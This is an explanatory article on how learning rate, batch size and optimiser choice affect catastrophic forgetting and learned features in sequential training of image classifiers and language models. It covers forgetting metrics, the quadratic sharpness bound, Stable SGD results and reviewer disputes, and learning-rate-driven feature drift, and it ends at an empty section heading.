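# How the optimiser, learning rate and batch size affect forgetting and learned features in sequential training

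## Sequential training, forgetting and the three settings

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network's predictions fit a set of examples. In sequential training, one network learns several tasks or datasets in turn, usually without access to the earlier data. Each step then aims to lower the loss on the current task only, and it may raise the loss on earlier ones. Researchers call the resulting drop in performance on earlier tasks forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Its size depends partly on three settings needed for any training run, which are the learning rate, the batch size and the optimiser.

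Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and a common test divides the classes into 20 tasks of five. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) trained a smaller version of ResNet18, a standard image network, on the 20 tasks one after another in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*. With no precaution against forgetting, the network averaged 40.4 per cent accuracy across all 20 tasks by the end. Training on all the tasks together gave 64.8 per cent.

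Language models go through sequential training in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, narrower dataset, such as one that teaches the model to follow instructions. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each on a set of assistant dialogues and tracked their scores on six tests of general ability, which fell in every model. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a tiny model on a longer sequence of four tasks (addition, digit reversal, digit sorting and addition modulo 1000), and its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed when training moved to the next.

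### Measuring what a network forgets

Write $a_{t,i}$ for the accuracy on task $i$ after training has finished on task $t$. Average accuracy after $T$ tasks is the mean over all of them:

$$A_T=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}a_{T,i}$$

Average forgetting compares the final accuracy on each old task with the best accuracy the network had on it before the last task. In the form that *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) gives, it is

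$$F_T=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{t\in\{i,\dots,T-1\}}a_{t,i}-a_{T,i}\Big)$$

The last task does not enter the sum, since nothing has come after it. A made-up run with three tasks shows the arithmetic:

| Accuracy (per cent) | after task 1 | after task 2 | after task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Task 2 | – | 88 | 80 |
| Task 3 | – | – | 85 |

Average accuracy is (70 + 80 + 85)/3, or 78.3 per cent. Accuracy has fallen from its peak by 20 points on task 1 and 8 points on task 2, so average forgetting is 14 points. Retention is the accuracy that remains on earlier tasks, here 70 per cent on task 1 and 80 per cent on task 2. The diagonal of the table shows the accuracy on each task directly after the network has learned it. *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022) calls the mean of these values learning accuracy, which is 87.7 per cent here.

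A network can forget less than another and still perform worse on the old task. One that reaches 60 per cent accuracy on a task and later drops to 55 has forgotten 5 points, while one that drops from 90 to 75 has forgotten 15 but is still 20 points more accurate. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that a change in accuracy also mixes the loss of old knowledge with backward transfer, the improvement that a new task sometimes brings to an old one. If new training lowers accuracy on the old task by 8 points through forgetting and raises it by 5 through transfer, measured forgetting is only 3 points, and it is negative if the transfer is larger than the loss.

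For language models, researchers often measure forgetting as a rise in loss instead of a fall in accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues use this version in their theory as well. If $w_1$ are the weights at the end of task 1, $w_2$ the weights at the end of task 2, and $L_1$ the loss on task 1, then

$$F_1=L_1(w_2)-L_1(w_1)$$

For a language model, $L_1$ may be the loss on text like that used in pretraining. This loss reflects small changes in the model's probabilities even when its top answer, and therefore its accuracy, stays the same.

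### Steps, epochs and update rules

One update of the weights is a step. At each step the training program draws a batch of $B$ examples and computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The program averages the gradients of the $B$ examples and moves the weights the other way. Plain stochastic gradient descent (plain SGD) does nothing more than this:

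$$g_t=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_t;x_j,y_j),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,g_t$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\ell$ for the loss on one example, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $B$ for the batch size. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset, and a larger one averages some of the noise away.

An epoch is one pass through the current task's training data, so the number of steps in it depends on the batch size. In *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning* (Zhang, Dou and Wu, 2022), one task could have 5,000 images and the batch size was 16, which makes about 313 steps per epoch. A batch size of 256 would make 20. Raising the batch size while keeping the number of epochs fixed therefore also cuts the number of updates, here by a factor of about 16, and either change could cause a difference in forgetting.

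SGD with momentum replaces the gradient by a running sum of past gradients, the velocity $v$. In the form that PyTorch, a widely used software library for training networks, implements, with the time indices shifted to match the formula above, it reads

$$v_t=\mu\,v_{t-1}+g_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,v_t$$

With a steady gradient $g$, the velocity builds up to $g/(1-\mu)$. At the common value $\mu=0.9$, that is ten times the gradient, so the weights eventually move ten times as far per step as under plain SGD with the same learning rate.

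Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad s_t=\beta_2s_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\qquad \hat s_t=\frac{s_t}{1-\beta_2^t},\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat s_t}+\varepsilon}$$

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first; the divisions in the second line correct for that. *Compare different SG-Schemes based on large least square problems* (2025) lists the defaults as $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, where $\varepsilon$ keeps the result of the division from becoming extremely large when $\hat s_t$ is close to zero. At $t=1$ the corrected averages are $g_1$ and $g_1^2$, so dividing by $\sqrt{\hat s_t}$ cancels the size of the gradient, and the weight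 moves by almost exactly $\eta$ whether its gradient is 0.001 or 10. Later steps also stay roughly of size $\eta$.

Optimisers that rescale each weight's update in this way are called adaptive. RMSProp, an older relative of Adam, uses the average of squared gradients but not the average of gradients. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, adds weight decay to Adam by also shrinking every weight by a small fixed proportion at each step, separately from the gradient update.

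Muon is more recent and works on whole matrices. Most weights in a network sit in matrices that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's inputs. Any update to such a matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength (its singular value), and under SGD a few strong directions usually dominate. Muon collects momentum as SGD does and then makes the result approximately orthogonal, which sets all the strengths close to 1. Directions with strengths 10 and 0.1 would both end up near 1. If the momentum matrix factors as $M_t=U\Sigma V^\top$, with the strengths on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, the update is approximately

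$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,UV^\top$$

Computing the factors exactly at every step would be slow, so PyTorch's *Muon* approximates $UV^\top$ with five rounds of the Newton–Schulz iteration, which repeatedly applies a matrix polynomial. Muon applies only to the two-dimensional weight matrices of hidden layers. A standard optimiser such as AdamW handles the biases and the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), so a network "trained with Muon" normally uses two optimisers.

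In these formulas, a learning rate of 0.001 means something different for each optimiser. Plain SGD multiplies it by the gradient, Adam moves each weight by about that amount, and Muon spreads it over the directions of a matrix. PyTorch has a scaling option for Muon meant to let users reuse a learning rate tuned for AdamW. An experiment that changes the optimiser but keeps the same learning rate setting therefore also changes the effective learning rate.

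### Features and the output layer

The layers of a network before the last turn an input into a list of activations, $h(x)$. These are its features, or its representation of the input. The output layer then combines them, in most classifiers by a single matrix multiplication,

$$z=V\,h(x)+b,$$

and the largest entry of $z$ is the predicted class. An old task can therefore fail in two quite different ways. The features may no longer separate its classes. Or they may separate them as well as before, while the output layer no longer combines them correctly.

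Suppose one feature is high for cats and low for dogs, and the output layer uses a threshold on it to tell them apart. Training on cars and lorries then raises the feature's typical value, so that every dog scores above the threshold and is classified as a cat. The feature still distinguishes the two animals, and a new threshold fitted on a handful of old pictures would restore the accuracy.

Real networks behave much like this. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which retraining only the final layer largely recovered the performance on past tasks. Their own results point the same way. They trained a network on 18 tasks of ten classes each from TinyImageNet, a larger image collection, using settings based on Stable SGD, the recipe of Mirzadeh and colleagues with a large learning rate and small batches. Average accuracy at the end was 39.9 per cent. Mixing in 1,000 stored examples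 from old tasks raised it to 57.7. Yet the quality of the representation, which they measured by fine-tuning the network on tasks it had never trained on and averaging the accuracy, moved only from 58.6 to 59.8. A small number of old examples repaired most of the damage and left the features about as good as they had been. (The measure is not a pure reading of the features, since fine-tuning also adjusts the earlier layers. Retraining the output layer alone is the stricter test.)

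Continued training can eventually erase features too. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on English and French text, then continued training on English alone. French disappeared from the model's output well before step 100. To test whether the model had also lost its internal representation of French, they compared its activations for real French sentences with those for the same sentences with their tokens shuffled, since a model that can no longer encode the meaning treats the two alike. This loss began only after about 100 steps. The model recovered French immediately when French text returned before that point, but relearning was markedly harder when it returned later. The same fall in French output can therefore reflect either a quick change in behaviour or a real loss of the representation, depending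 on when it is measured.

### Sharpness

Imagine a network with a single weight $w$, and plot the loss on an old task against it. At the end of training on that task the weight sits near the bottom of a valley, at $w^*$. Close to the bottom the valley is roughly a parabola:

$$L(w)\approx L(w^*)+\tfrac12\,\lambda\,(w-w^*)^2$$

The curvature $\lambda$ is the second derivative of the loss. If a later task moves the weight 0.5 away from the bottom of the valley, the old task's loss rises by 0.25 when $\lambda=2$ and by 2.5 when $\lambda=20$. Researchers also call this curvature sharpness, and they describe a valley with low sharpness as flat or wide.

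A real network has millions of weights or more, and the curvature of the loss differs from one direction to another. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Rofin and colleagues define sharpness as the largest eigenvalue, and Mirzadeh and colleagues use the same number to measure the width of a minimum. This number is convenient, but it describes only the direction of greatest curvature. The loss can be almost flat in nearly all the others, and a later task may not push the weights along the sharply curved one.

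### Comparing runs at equal new-task performance

A network trained with a learning rate of zero forgets nothing, but it also learns nothing. Sanati and colleagues define forgetting through the consistency of a model's predictions instead of its accuracy, and in their theory, too, an update that ignores new data entirely counts as free of forgetting. In their regression experiments, which varied the momentum and the size of the network, training was most efficient at a moderate level of forgetting, not at the lowest. This conflict between retaining old knowledge and learning from new data is known as the stability–plasticity dilemma. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) describes it for language models, treating the knowledge a model retains as stability and its performance after fine-tuning as plasticity.

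The amount of forgetting alone is therefore weak evidence about a setting. A low learning rate may look good only because the run stopped before it had learned much, even if every run had the same number of steps. Marek and colleagues found that, at low learning rates, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a run at a tenth of the rate needs about ten times as many steps to reach the same loss. The fair test is a matched comparison, which compares runs once they have reached the same performance on the new task. Marek and colleagues trained small models on English to a fixed loss, then on Spanish until every run had reached that same loss, and then compared how much English each had forgotten. Rofin and colleagues compare their models at equal loss on the fine-tuning data.

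Another way to compare training methods is to plot the whole trade-off between learning and forgetting. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran each method at many learning rates, saved the model at several points in each run, and plotted learning against forgetting for all the saved models. The outer edge of a method's points shows the least forgetting it achieved at each level of new-task performance. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, has a reputation for learning less and forgetting less than ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues reproduced that result when they compared the methods only at the learning rate where each learned best. Over the full range of learning rates, however, for every LoRA model there was an ordinarily fine-tuned model that forgot less and had learned at least as much.

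A matched comparison can still mislead if it matches the wrong quantity. Two models with equal training loss can perform differently on new examples of the same task, since one may have memorised more. Liu and colleagues avoid this in their smaller experiments by matching loss on held-out data. Many of the older image experiments match nothing and report average accuracy and average forgetting after a fixed number of epochs. Where a paper also reports learning accuracy, readers can at least tell whether a run that forgot little had learned much in the first place.

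The question is which learning rate, batch size and optimiser lose the least performance on old tasks for a given gain on the new one, and whether the same choices produce the best features. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2022 that they do. In their experiments, a large learning rate, small batches and plain SGD gave the best representation, which agrees with what Mirzadeh and colleagues had found for forgetting.

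## Why curvature and distance moved determine forgetting

Mirzadeh and colleagues trace forgetting to the sharpness of the minimum reached on the old task and the distance that training on the new task then moves the weights. Both quantities already appear in the one-weight parabola, which their paper extends to a whole network. They used the result to choose the learning rate, batch size and amount of dropout.

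### The quadratic bound

Write $\Delta w=w_2-w_1$ for the move from the weights at the end of the old task to those at the end of the new one. A second-order Taylor expansion estimates the old task's loss at $w_2$ from its value, slope and curvature at $w_1$:

$$L_1(w_2)\approx L_1(w_1)+\Delta w^\top\nabla L_1(w_1)+\tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top H_1\,\Delta w$$

Here $H_1$ is the Hessian of $L_1$ at $w_1$. If training on the old task has converged, the gradient there is close to zero and the middle term drops out. Taking $L_1(w_1)$ over to the left side leaves the forgetting:

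$$F_1=L_1(w_2)-L_1(w_1)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top H_1\,\Delta w=\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i\,(u_i^\top\Delta w)^2$$

The sum splits the move into components along the eigenvectors $u_i$ of the Hessian and multiplies the square of each component by the curvature $\lambda_i$ in that direction. At a minimum no curvature is negative, so putting the largest one, $\lambda_{\max}$, in place of all the others cannot lower the sum. The squared components add up to the squared length of the move, which gives the bound:

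$$F_1\lesssim\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert\Delta w\rVert^2$$

Suppose the new task moves the weights a distance of 0.3. At sharpness 10, the old task's loss can rise by at most ½ × 10 × 0.09 = 0.45, and at sharpness 1, by at most 0.045. Doubling the distance to 0.6 quadruples both limits, to 1.8 and 0.18. Multiplying the distance by a given factor therefore raises the limit more than multiplying the sharpness by the same factor, and moving a little over three times as far cancels the benefit of a minimum ten times as flat.

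### What each setting does to sharpness and distance

A high learning rate tends to end training in a flatter minimum, but it also means larger steps on the next task, which can carry the weights further from the old minimum. Mirzadeh and colleagues call it "a double-edged sword". The one-weight parabola illustrates the first effect. Each full-gradient step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$, so if $\lambda$ is larger than $2/\eta$, the weight overshoots by more each time and cannot settle. A learning rate of 0.1 thus rules out valleys with a curvature above 20, while a rate of 0.01 rules out only those above 200.

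They solve this by separating the two effects in time. The network trains at a high learning rate on the first task, when it has nothing to forget yet, and at a lower rate on each later task.

They recommend small batches because earlier studies had linked their noisier gradients to flatter minima. They also recommend dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Dropout penalises curvature with respect to the hidden activations and tends to keep the weights small. It also encourages the network to store the same information in several units, which should leave fewer directions in which the old loss is steep. They are wary of weight decay because, in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each batch, it has the same effect as a rising learning rate and so may increase the distance the weights move.

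The sharpness of the *new* task's minimum also affects how far the weights move, because training usually stops short of the minimum. If the new loss is a parabola with curvature $\lambda_2$ and training stops once the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest value, the weights end up $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda_2}$ from the minimum. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, that distance is 0.1 when the curvature is 2, and 0.2 when it is 0.5. Training can therefore stop closer to the old weights when the new minimum is flatter. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that longer training shrinks this advantage. They add that flat minima tend to have smaller weights, and that minima close to zero are also close to each other.

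Stable SGD combines dropout, small batches and a large initial learning rate that falls by a fixed factor after every task. The opposite regime, called plastic or naive, uses a constant learning rate and no dropout.

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that SGD should suit sequential training better than Adam. They cite as evidence that SGD often generalises better in ordinary single-task training, and that most earlier work on reducing forgetting already used it. They did not measure how much a network forgets under Adam.

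### Where the approximation breaks down

The derivation drops the gradient (slope) term by assuming that the network has finished learning the old task. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured that term in small networks trained with plain SGD on pairs of two-class image tasks. After 20 steps on the new task, Kwapong calculated how much of the estimated damage to the old task came from slope and how much from curvature. In networks that had learned the old task to an average accuracy of 97 to 99 per cent, the old task's remaining gradient was only 2 to 7 per cent as large as the new task's. Slope made up 10 to 12 per cent of the estimated damage where forgetting was fast, and 25 to 35 per cent where it was slow.

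By contrast, a small convolutional network that averaged only 78 per cent on its tasks had a leftover gradient nearly as large as the new task's in the slow setting, and slope accounted for 57 per cent of the damage. The slope term grows in proportion to the distance moved and the curvature term in proportion to its square, so a leftover gradient matters most for short moves. In the example above, with sharpness 1 and a distance of 0.3, a leftover gradient of 0.5 in the direction of the move would add 0.15 to the loss, more than three times the most that curvature can add.

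The other assumption is that the weights move a short enough distance for the loss to keep its parabolic shape. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad for long moves. They defend it with earlier observations that, in networks with far more weights than they need, the loss is almost convex in a reasonable neighbourhood of a minimum. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Local vs Global continual learning* that a flat minimum lets training on a new task move the weights further without harming the old task, but only as long as they stay near that minimum.

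How far a network can move before the estimate fails depends on the training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares the quadratic estimate with the measured loss of language models after fine-tuning on code. The estimate was close at low fine-tuning rates, but the models usually forgot less than it predicted, and the gap widened as the rate rose. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) examines image networks whose weights move too far for the bound to be informative. Sharpness still correlated clearly with forgetting, so the relationship seems to hold beyond the range where the derivation explains it.

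### Why the bound is loose in large networks

Forgetting equals the bound only if the whole move is along directions with the highest curvature. Suppose a network has a million weights, with a curvature of 10 in ten directions and zero in all the others. A random move puts on average one millionth of its squared length along each direction. For a move of length 0.3, the expected forgetting is ½ × (10 × 10 / 1,000,000) × 0.09, or 0.0000045. The bound is 0.45, which is 100,000 times as large.

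For random moves, forgetting depends on the average curvature over all directions, not the largest. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept this, and treat the largest eigenvalue as a convenient stand-in that works if the training regime lowers all the eigenvalues together. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the bound would be too loose for realistic problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that earlier work had found that gradients lie mostly within a small set of high-curvature directions, rather than pointing in random ones.

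Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later tested this directly in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*. They measured how much of the new task's update lies along the directions in which the old task's loss is most sharply curved. Nearly 10 per cent of the update, by squared length, lay along the sharpest 0.06 per cent of directions, compared with about 0.06 per cent for a random update. The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similar data cannot fully explain it.

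They rewrite the quadratic estimate with alignment as a factor of its own:

$$F_1\approx\tfrac12\;\alpha\;\lVert\Delta w\rVert^2\;\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H_1)}{d}$$

The fraction is the average curvature over all $d$ weights, and $\alpha$ is 1 for a random move. In their experiments $\alpha$ was on the order of 1,000, so assuming a random direction can underestimate forgetting by that factor. The bound is still loose, because about nine tenths of the update lies outside the sharpest directions, but it is much tighter than it would be for a random move.

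Peng and colleagues attribute the alignment to the weight matrices learned on the old task, in which a few directions are much stronger than the rest. The old task's curvature and the new task's gradients both depend on these matrices, which concentrate them in the same small subspace. In their theory of linear networks, the effect is minimal with one layer but already appears with two. Training settings can therefore affect forgetting through alignment as well as through sharpness and distance, but Mirzadeh and colleagues did not measure alignment.

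### Testing sharpness and distance separately

In their most direct test, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained many small networks that differed in dropout, learning rate, decay, batch size and random starting point. All reached roughly 90 per cent accuracy on the second task, so they were nearly matched on how well they had learned it. Across these networks, the product of sharpness and squared distance correlated strongly with forgetting. The result held on two task sequences made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each task in Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels of every image in its own fixed way, and each task in Rotated MNIST rotates the images by its own fixed angle.

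*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same bound to language models fine-tuned on one task after another. The sharpness of the first task's minimum accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in forgetting. However, this result compares different first tasks, so it gives little evidence about the effect of changing a training setting on the same task.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested every combination of the two regimes across two Permuted MNIST tasks. The stable regime used dropout of 0.25, a learning rate decay of 0.4 and batches of 16. The plastic regime used batches of 256, with no dropout or learning rate decay.

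| Old task | New task | Forgetting | Sharpness after old task | Reported size of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 1.61 | 2.19 | 73.1 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.77 | 2.21 | 174.4 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.45 | 7.72 | 74.7 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.37 | 7.73 | 178.4 |

The regime on the old task changed the sharpness but barely changed the distance moved, while the regime on the new task changed only the distance. Both regimes affected forgetting, but the old task's had the larger effect. Making the old task's regime stable cut forgetting by a factor of 7.7 when the new task's regime was also stable, and by 4.1 when it was plastic. Making the new task's regime stable cut forgetting by a factor of 3.0 when the old task's regime was also stable, and by 1.6 when it was plastic.

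The last column probably gives squared distances. Networks of this kind in the same study had weights with a norm of about 15 to 25, so two such sets of weights can be at most about 50 apart. With squared distances, the order of the four runs agrees with the bound. If the values were plain distances, squaring them would make the bound higher for the stable–plastic run than for the plastic–stable run, although the plastic–stable run forgot far more.

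Forgetting fell by a larger factor than sharpness did. The old task's sharpness was 3.5 times lower in the stable regime than in the plastic one, while forgetting was 4.1 or 7.7 times lower. This does not contradict the formula, which sets only an upper limit, but it suggests that the stable regime also reduced forgetting in some other way. Dropout is an obvious candidate, since it may spread the old task's knowledge over more units.

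### The results on 20 tasks

In the larger comparison, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained networks on 20 tasks in a row, for one epoch each. They tested Stable SGD against naive SGD and three methods designed to reduce forgetting. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) adds a penalty for changing weights that were important to earlier tasks. A-GEM stores a few old examples and corrects any update that would raise the average loss on them. ER-Reservoir is a form of replay, which mixes stored examples into the training data. A-GEM and ER-Reservoir each stored one example per class per task. Each table cell gives the final average accuracy in per cent, then average forgetting in percentage points.

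| Method | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive SGD | 44.4 / 53 | 46.3 / 52 | 40.4 / 31 |
| EWC | 70.7 / 23 | 48.5 / 48 | 42.7 / 28 |
| A-GEM | 65.7 / 29 | 55.3 / 42 | 50.7 / 19 |
| ER-Reservoir | 72.4 / 16 | 69.2 / 21 | 46.9 / 21 |
| Stable SGD | 80.1 / 9 | 70.8 / 10 | 59.9 / 8 |
| All tasks together | 86.5 / 0 | 87.3 / 0 | 64.8 / 0 |

Stable SGD came first on all three sequences without storing old examples, although its lead over replay on Rotated MNIST was small. Mirzadeh and colleagues used SGD with momentum in all their experiments, so Stable SGD is not plain SGD.

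We can also use the table to calculate how well each network learned the tasks in the first place. Adding 19/20 of the average forgetting to the final accuracy gives the mean of the network's best accuracies on the 20 tasks. This mean is about 95 per cent for naive SGD and 89 per cent for Stable SGD on Permuted MNIST, and 96 and 80 per cent on Rotated MNIST. Stable SGD's low forgetting on these two sequences therefore came partly from learning less.

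This is because the best MNIST settings started with a learning rate of 0.1 and multiplied it by 0.55 after every task, which takes it below 0.0005 by the tenth task. The trade-off was still worthwhile judging by final accuracy, but these are not matched comparisons.

Split CIFAR-100 provides better evidence. Naive SGD and Stable SGD learned almost equally well, with best accuracies of about 70 and 68 per cent, but their forgetting differed by 23 points. The learning rate decay was also much gentler, with a factor of 0.85 per task from an initial rate of 0.15. The quadratic bound may not explain the difference in forgetting, though. After a single epoch and at accuracies below 70 per cent, these networks had probably not converged on their tasks, so the dropped gradient term may have mattered as much as it did in Kwapong's half-trained network.

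Longer training did not remove the benefit. With ten epochs per task, Stable SGD reached 69.7 per cent accuracy on Split CIFAR-100, with 12 points of forgetting. Training on all tasks together reached 64.8 per cent in the main comparison, so that figure is not an upper limit.

### Which ingredient did the work, and how fair was the comparison?

All of these comparisons between regimes changed dropout, learning rate decay and batch size together. Mirzadeh and colleagues do not report an experiment that adds or removes one of them at a time, so the gain could come mostly from any one of them. Changing the batch size also changed the number of updates per epoch. Their search for the best naive settings included learning rates of 0.1 and 0.25, but the best result on both MNIST and CIFAR-100 came at 0.01, so a high rate without decay or dropout was evidently not enough to produce the gain.

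The paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS, where two of its four reviewers doubted its comparison with other methods. One suspected that the rival methods were poorly tuned, since their users could also choose a better learning rate, batch size or dropout. The other noted that some of these methods scored noticeably worse than in earlier publications. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that their search over settings had included the best ones from the original papers.

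The searches nevertheless differed greatly in size. The values listed for the 20-task experiments give 180 possible combinations for Stable SGD, 24 for EWC, and 8 each for naive SGD, A-GEM and ER-Reservoir.

They also retested the rival methods on Rotated MNIST with the stable regime. Accuracy rose from 48.5 to 61.4 per cent for EWC, from 55.3 to 71.1 for A-GEM and from 69.2 to 78.2 for ER-Reservoir. The regime helps other methods too, which removes most of Stable SGD's lead. Stable SGD's 70.8 per cent is about level with A-GEM and below ER-Reservoir.

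The first reviewer still found it hard to believe that EWC did worse than Stable SGD. EWC is ordinary SGD with an added penalty, so with a very weak penalty it should do about as well. The search had tried penalty strengths of 1, 10 and 100, but nothing close to zero. Both reviewers thought the main point, that ordinary SGD does surprisingly well with the right settings, would hold even if the competing methods were better tuned.

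A third reviewer ran the code and could not reproduce the results. Stable SGD scored 27.9 per cent on Permuted MNIST, 36.0 on Rotated MNIST and 49.6 on Split CIFAR-100, against the published 80.1, 70.8 and 59.9. Mirzadeh and colleagues blamed small errors in the uploaded code and supplied exact commands for two of the experiments. The reviewer obtained the published results with these commands, but warned that the results depended strongly on the choice of settings. The reviewers agreed to recommend acceptance after much discussion.

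## The learning rate used on the new task

The experiments with Stable SGD could not isolate the effect of the learning rate. Fine-tuning experiments on language models isolate it better, and in most of them a lower rate on the new task causes less forgetting.

*Robust Domain Adaptation for Pre-trained Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models* (2022) fine-tuned two multilingual translation models on English–French medical text. A learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ gave better medical translations than a smaller rate, but the models became much worse at translating between other languages, so the paper used the smaller rate as a compromise. This kind of comparison doesn't show whether the models forgot less at the smaller rate only because they learned less.

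### Forgetting at equal training loss

Rofin and colleagues tested this by comparing models at the same training loss. They fine-tuned four models, OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3, at a range of learning rates. They kept the rate constant after 20 warm-up steps, so the usual decay during training could not affect the comparison. Each run continued until the loss on held-out conversations stopped improving, or for 30,000 steps at most. During the runs, they measured general ability with six multiple-choice tests on science and common sense.

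At any given training loss, the models trained at higher learning rates did worse on these tests. On a second instruction dataset, Tülu 3, most of the forgetting happened at the very start. Accuracy then stayed almost level while the training loss kept falling.

Marek and colleagues found the same ordering in much smaller models, with 6 million weights, trained on English and then Spanish. Models trained on Spanish at a lower learning rate had forgotten less English by the time they reached the target loss.

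Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show how to balance forgetting against performance on held-out data, because they matched their runs only on training loss. They recommend the smallest learning rate that does not harm performance on the new task.

### How far the features move

To find out what the higher rates had changed, Rofin and colleagues measured feature drift. They recorded the activations of the base model and of the fine-tuned model at the same layer. The activations of each model form a matrix, and a singular value decomposition finds the $k$ directions in which they vary most. If the rows of $Q_{\text{base}}$ and $Q_{\text{FT}}$ hold these directions, the mean principal angle between the two models is

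$$\mathrm{MPA}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\,\sigma_i\big(Q_{\text{base}}Q_{\text{FT}}^\top\big)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. Suppose the activations have three dimensions and the base model's vary mostly within a horizontal plane. If fine-tuning tilts this plane by 30 degrees around a line that lies in it, one principal angle is 0 and the other is 30 degrees, so the mean is 15 degrees, or about 0.26 radians. Two models with the same plane have an angle of zero, even if they use the directions within it differently.

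The measure could therefore miss some changes, so they checked it with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into many features that are easier to interpret. On Gemma 3, the change in these features correlated almost perfectly with the mean principal angle.

At equal training loss, higher learning rates always rotated the features further from those of the base model. The angle grew fastest in the first steps of fine-tuning, when it already differed clearly between learning rates even though their training losses were still similar.

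### Why larger steps cause more drift

To explain the difference, Rofin and colleagues measured the loss and the angle at several points between the old and new weights for each of the first 100 updates. The angle increased roughly in proportion to the distance along the step, while the loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off. A step twice as long therefore causes about twice the drift but lowers the loss by less than twice as much.

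A one-weight parabola with curvature 10 makes the arithmetic visible. Let $L(w)=\tfrac12\cdot10\,w^2$, so that the gradient is $10w$. A step at learning rate $\eta$ moves the weight by $10\eta w$ and lowers the loss by

$$5w^2-5w^2(1-10\eta)^2=100\,\eta\,w^2(1-5\eta)$$

Dividing the movement by the fall in loss gives the drift per unit of loss removed:

$$\frac{10\,\eta\,w}{100\,\eta\,w^2(1-5\eta)}=\frac{1}{10\,w\,(1-5\eta)}$$

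For a given starting point, the movement per unit of loss removed is proportional to $1/(1-5\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This factor is 1.05 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 4 at 0.15, so removing the same amount of loss takes 3.8 times as much movement at the higher rate.

This calculation measures path length, which includes movements that later steps undo. At a rate of 0.15, a weight that starts at 1 jumps past the minimum to −0.5, then back to 0.25 and on to −0.125. It travels a total distance of 3 but ends up only 1 from where it started. At a rate of 0.01 it moves directly to the minimum, a distance of 1, so the net change is the same. Below a rate of 0.1 the weight never overshoots, and the path length to a given loss is also the same for every rate. A single large step still looks less efficient than a single small one, but small steps also become less efficient as they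 approach the minimum.

The per-step argument alone therefore cannot explain why the finished models differ. The measured angles compare each fine-tuned model directly with the base model, so they do show a net difference. The parabola has only one minimum, but a large network usually has many sets of weights that fit the new data equally well, and the learning rate can influence which of them training reaches.

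Rofin and colleagues reproduce this in a two-layer diagonal network, a toy model in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights, $u_iv_i$. The network has 100 features. The pretrained solution uses features 23 to 66, and the new task needs features 0 to 45. There are fewer training examples than features, so many solutions fit the data. They trained the network with small-batch SGD until the loss was close to zero. A small learning rate left much of the old solution in place, including features the new task did not need. A large learning rate fitted the new task just as well but erased much more of those features.

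They connect this with earlier theory on diagonal networks, in which SGD with large steps behaves as if it had started from smaller weights, so the network retains less of its starting point. In that theory's terms, small steps keep training in the lazy regime, where features barely change, and large steps push it into the rich regime. A sharper starting model has the same effect as a higher learning rate, because a step of the same size is then closer to the limit of stability.

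### How low the rate needs to be

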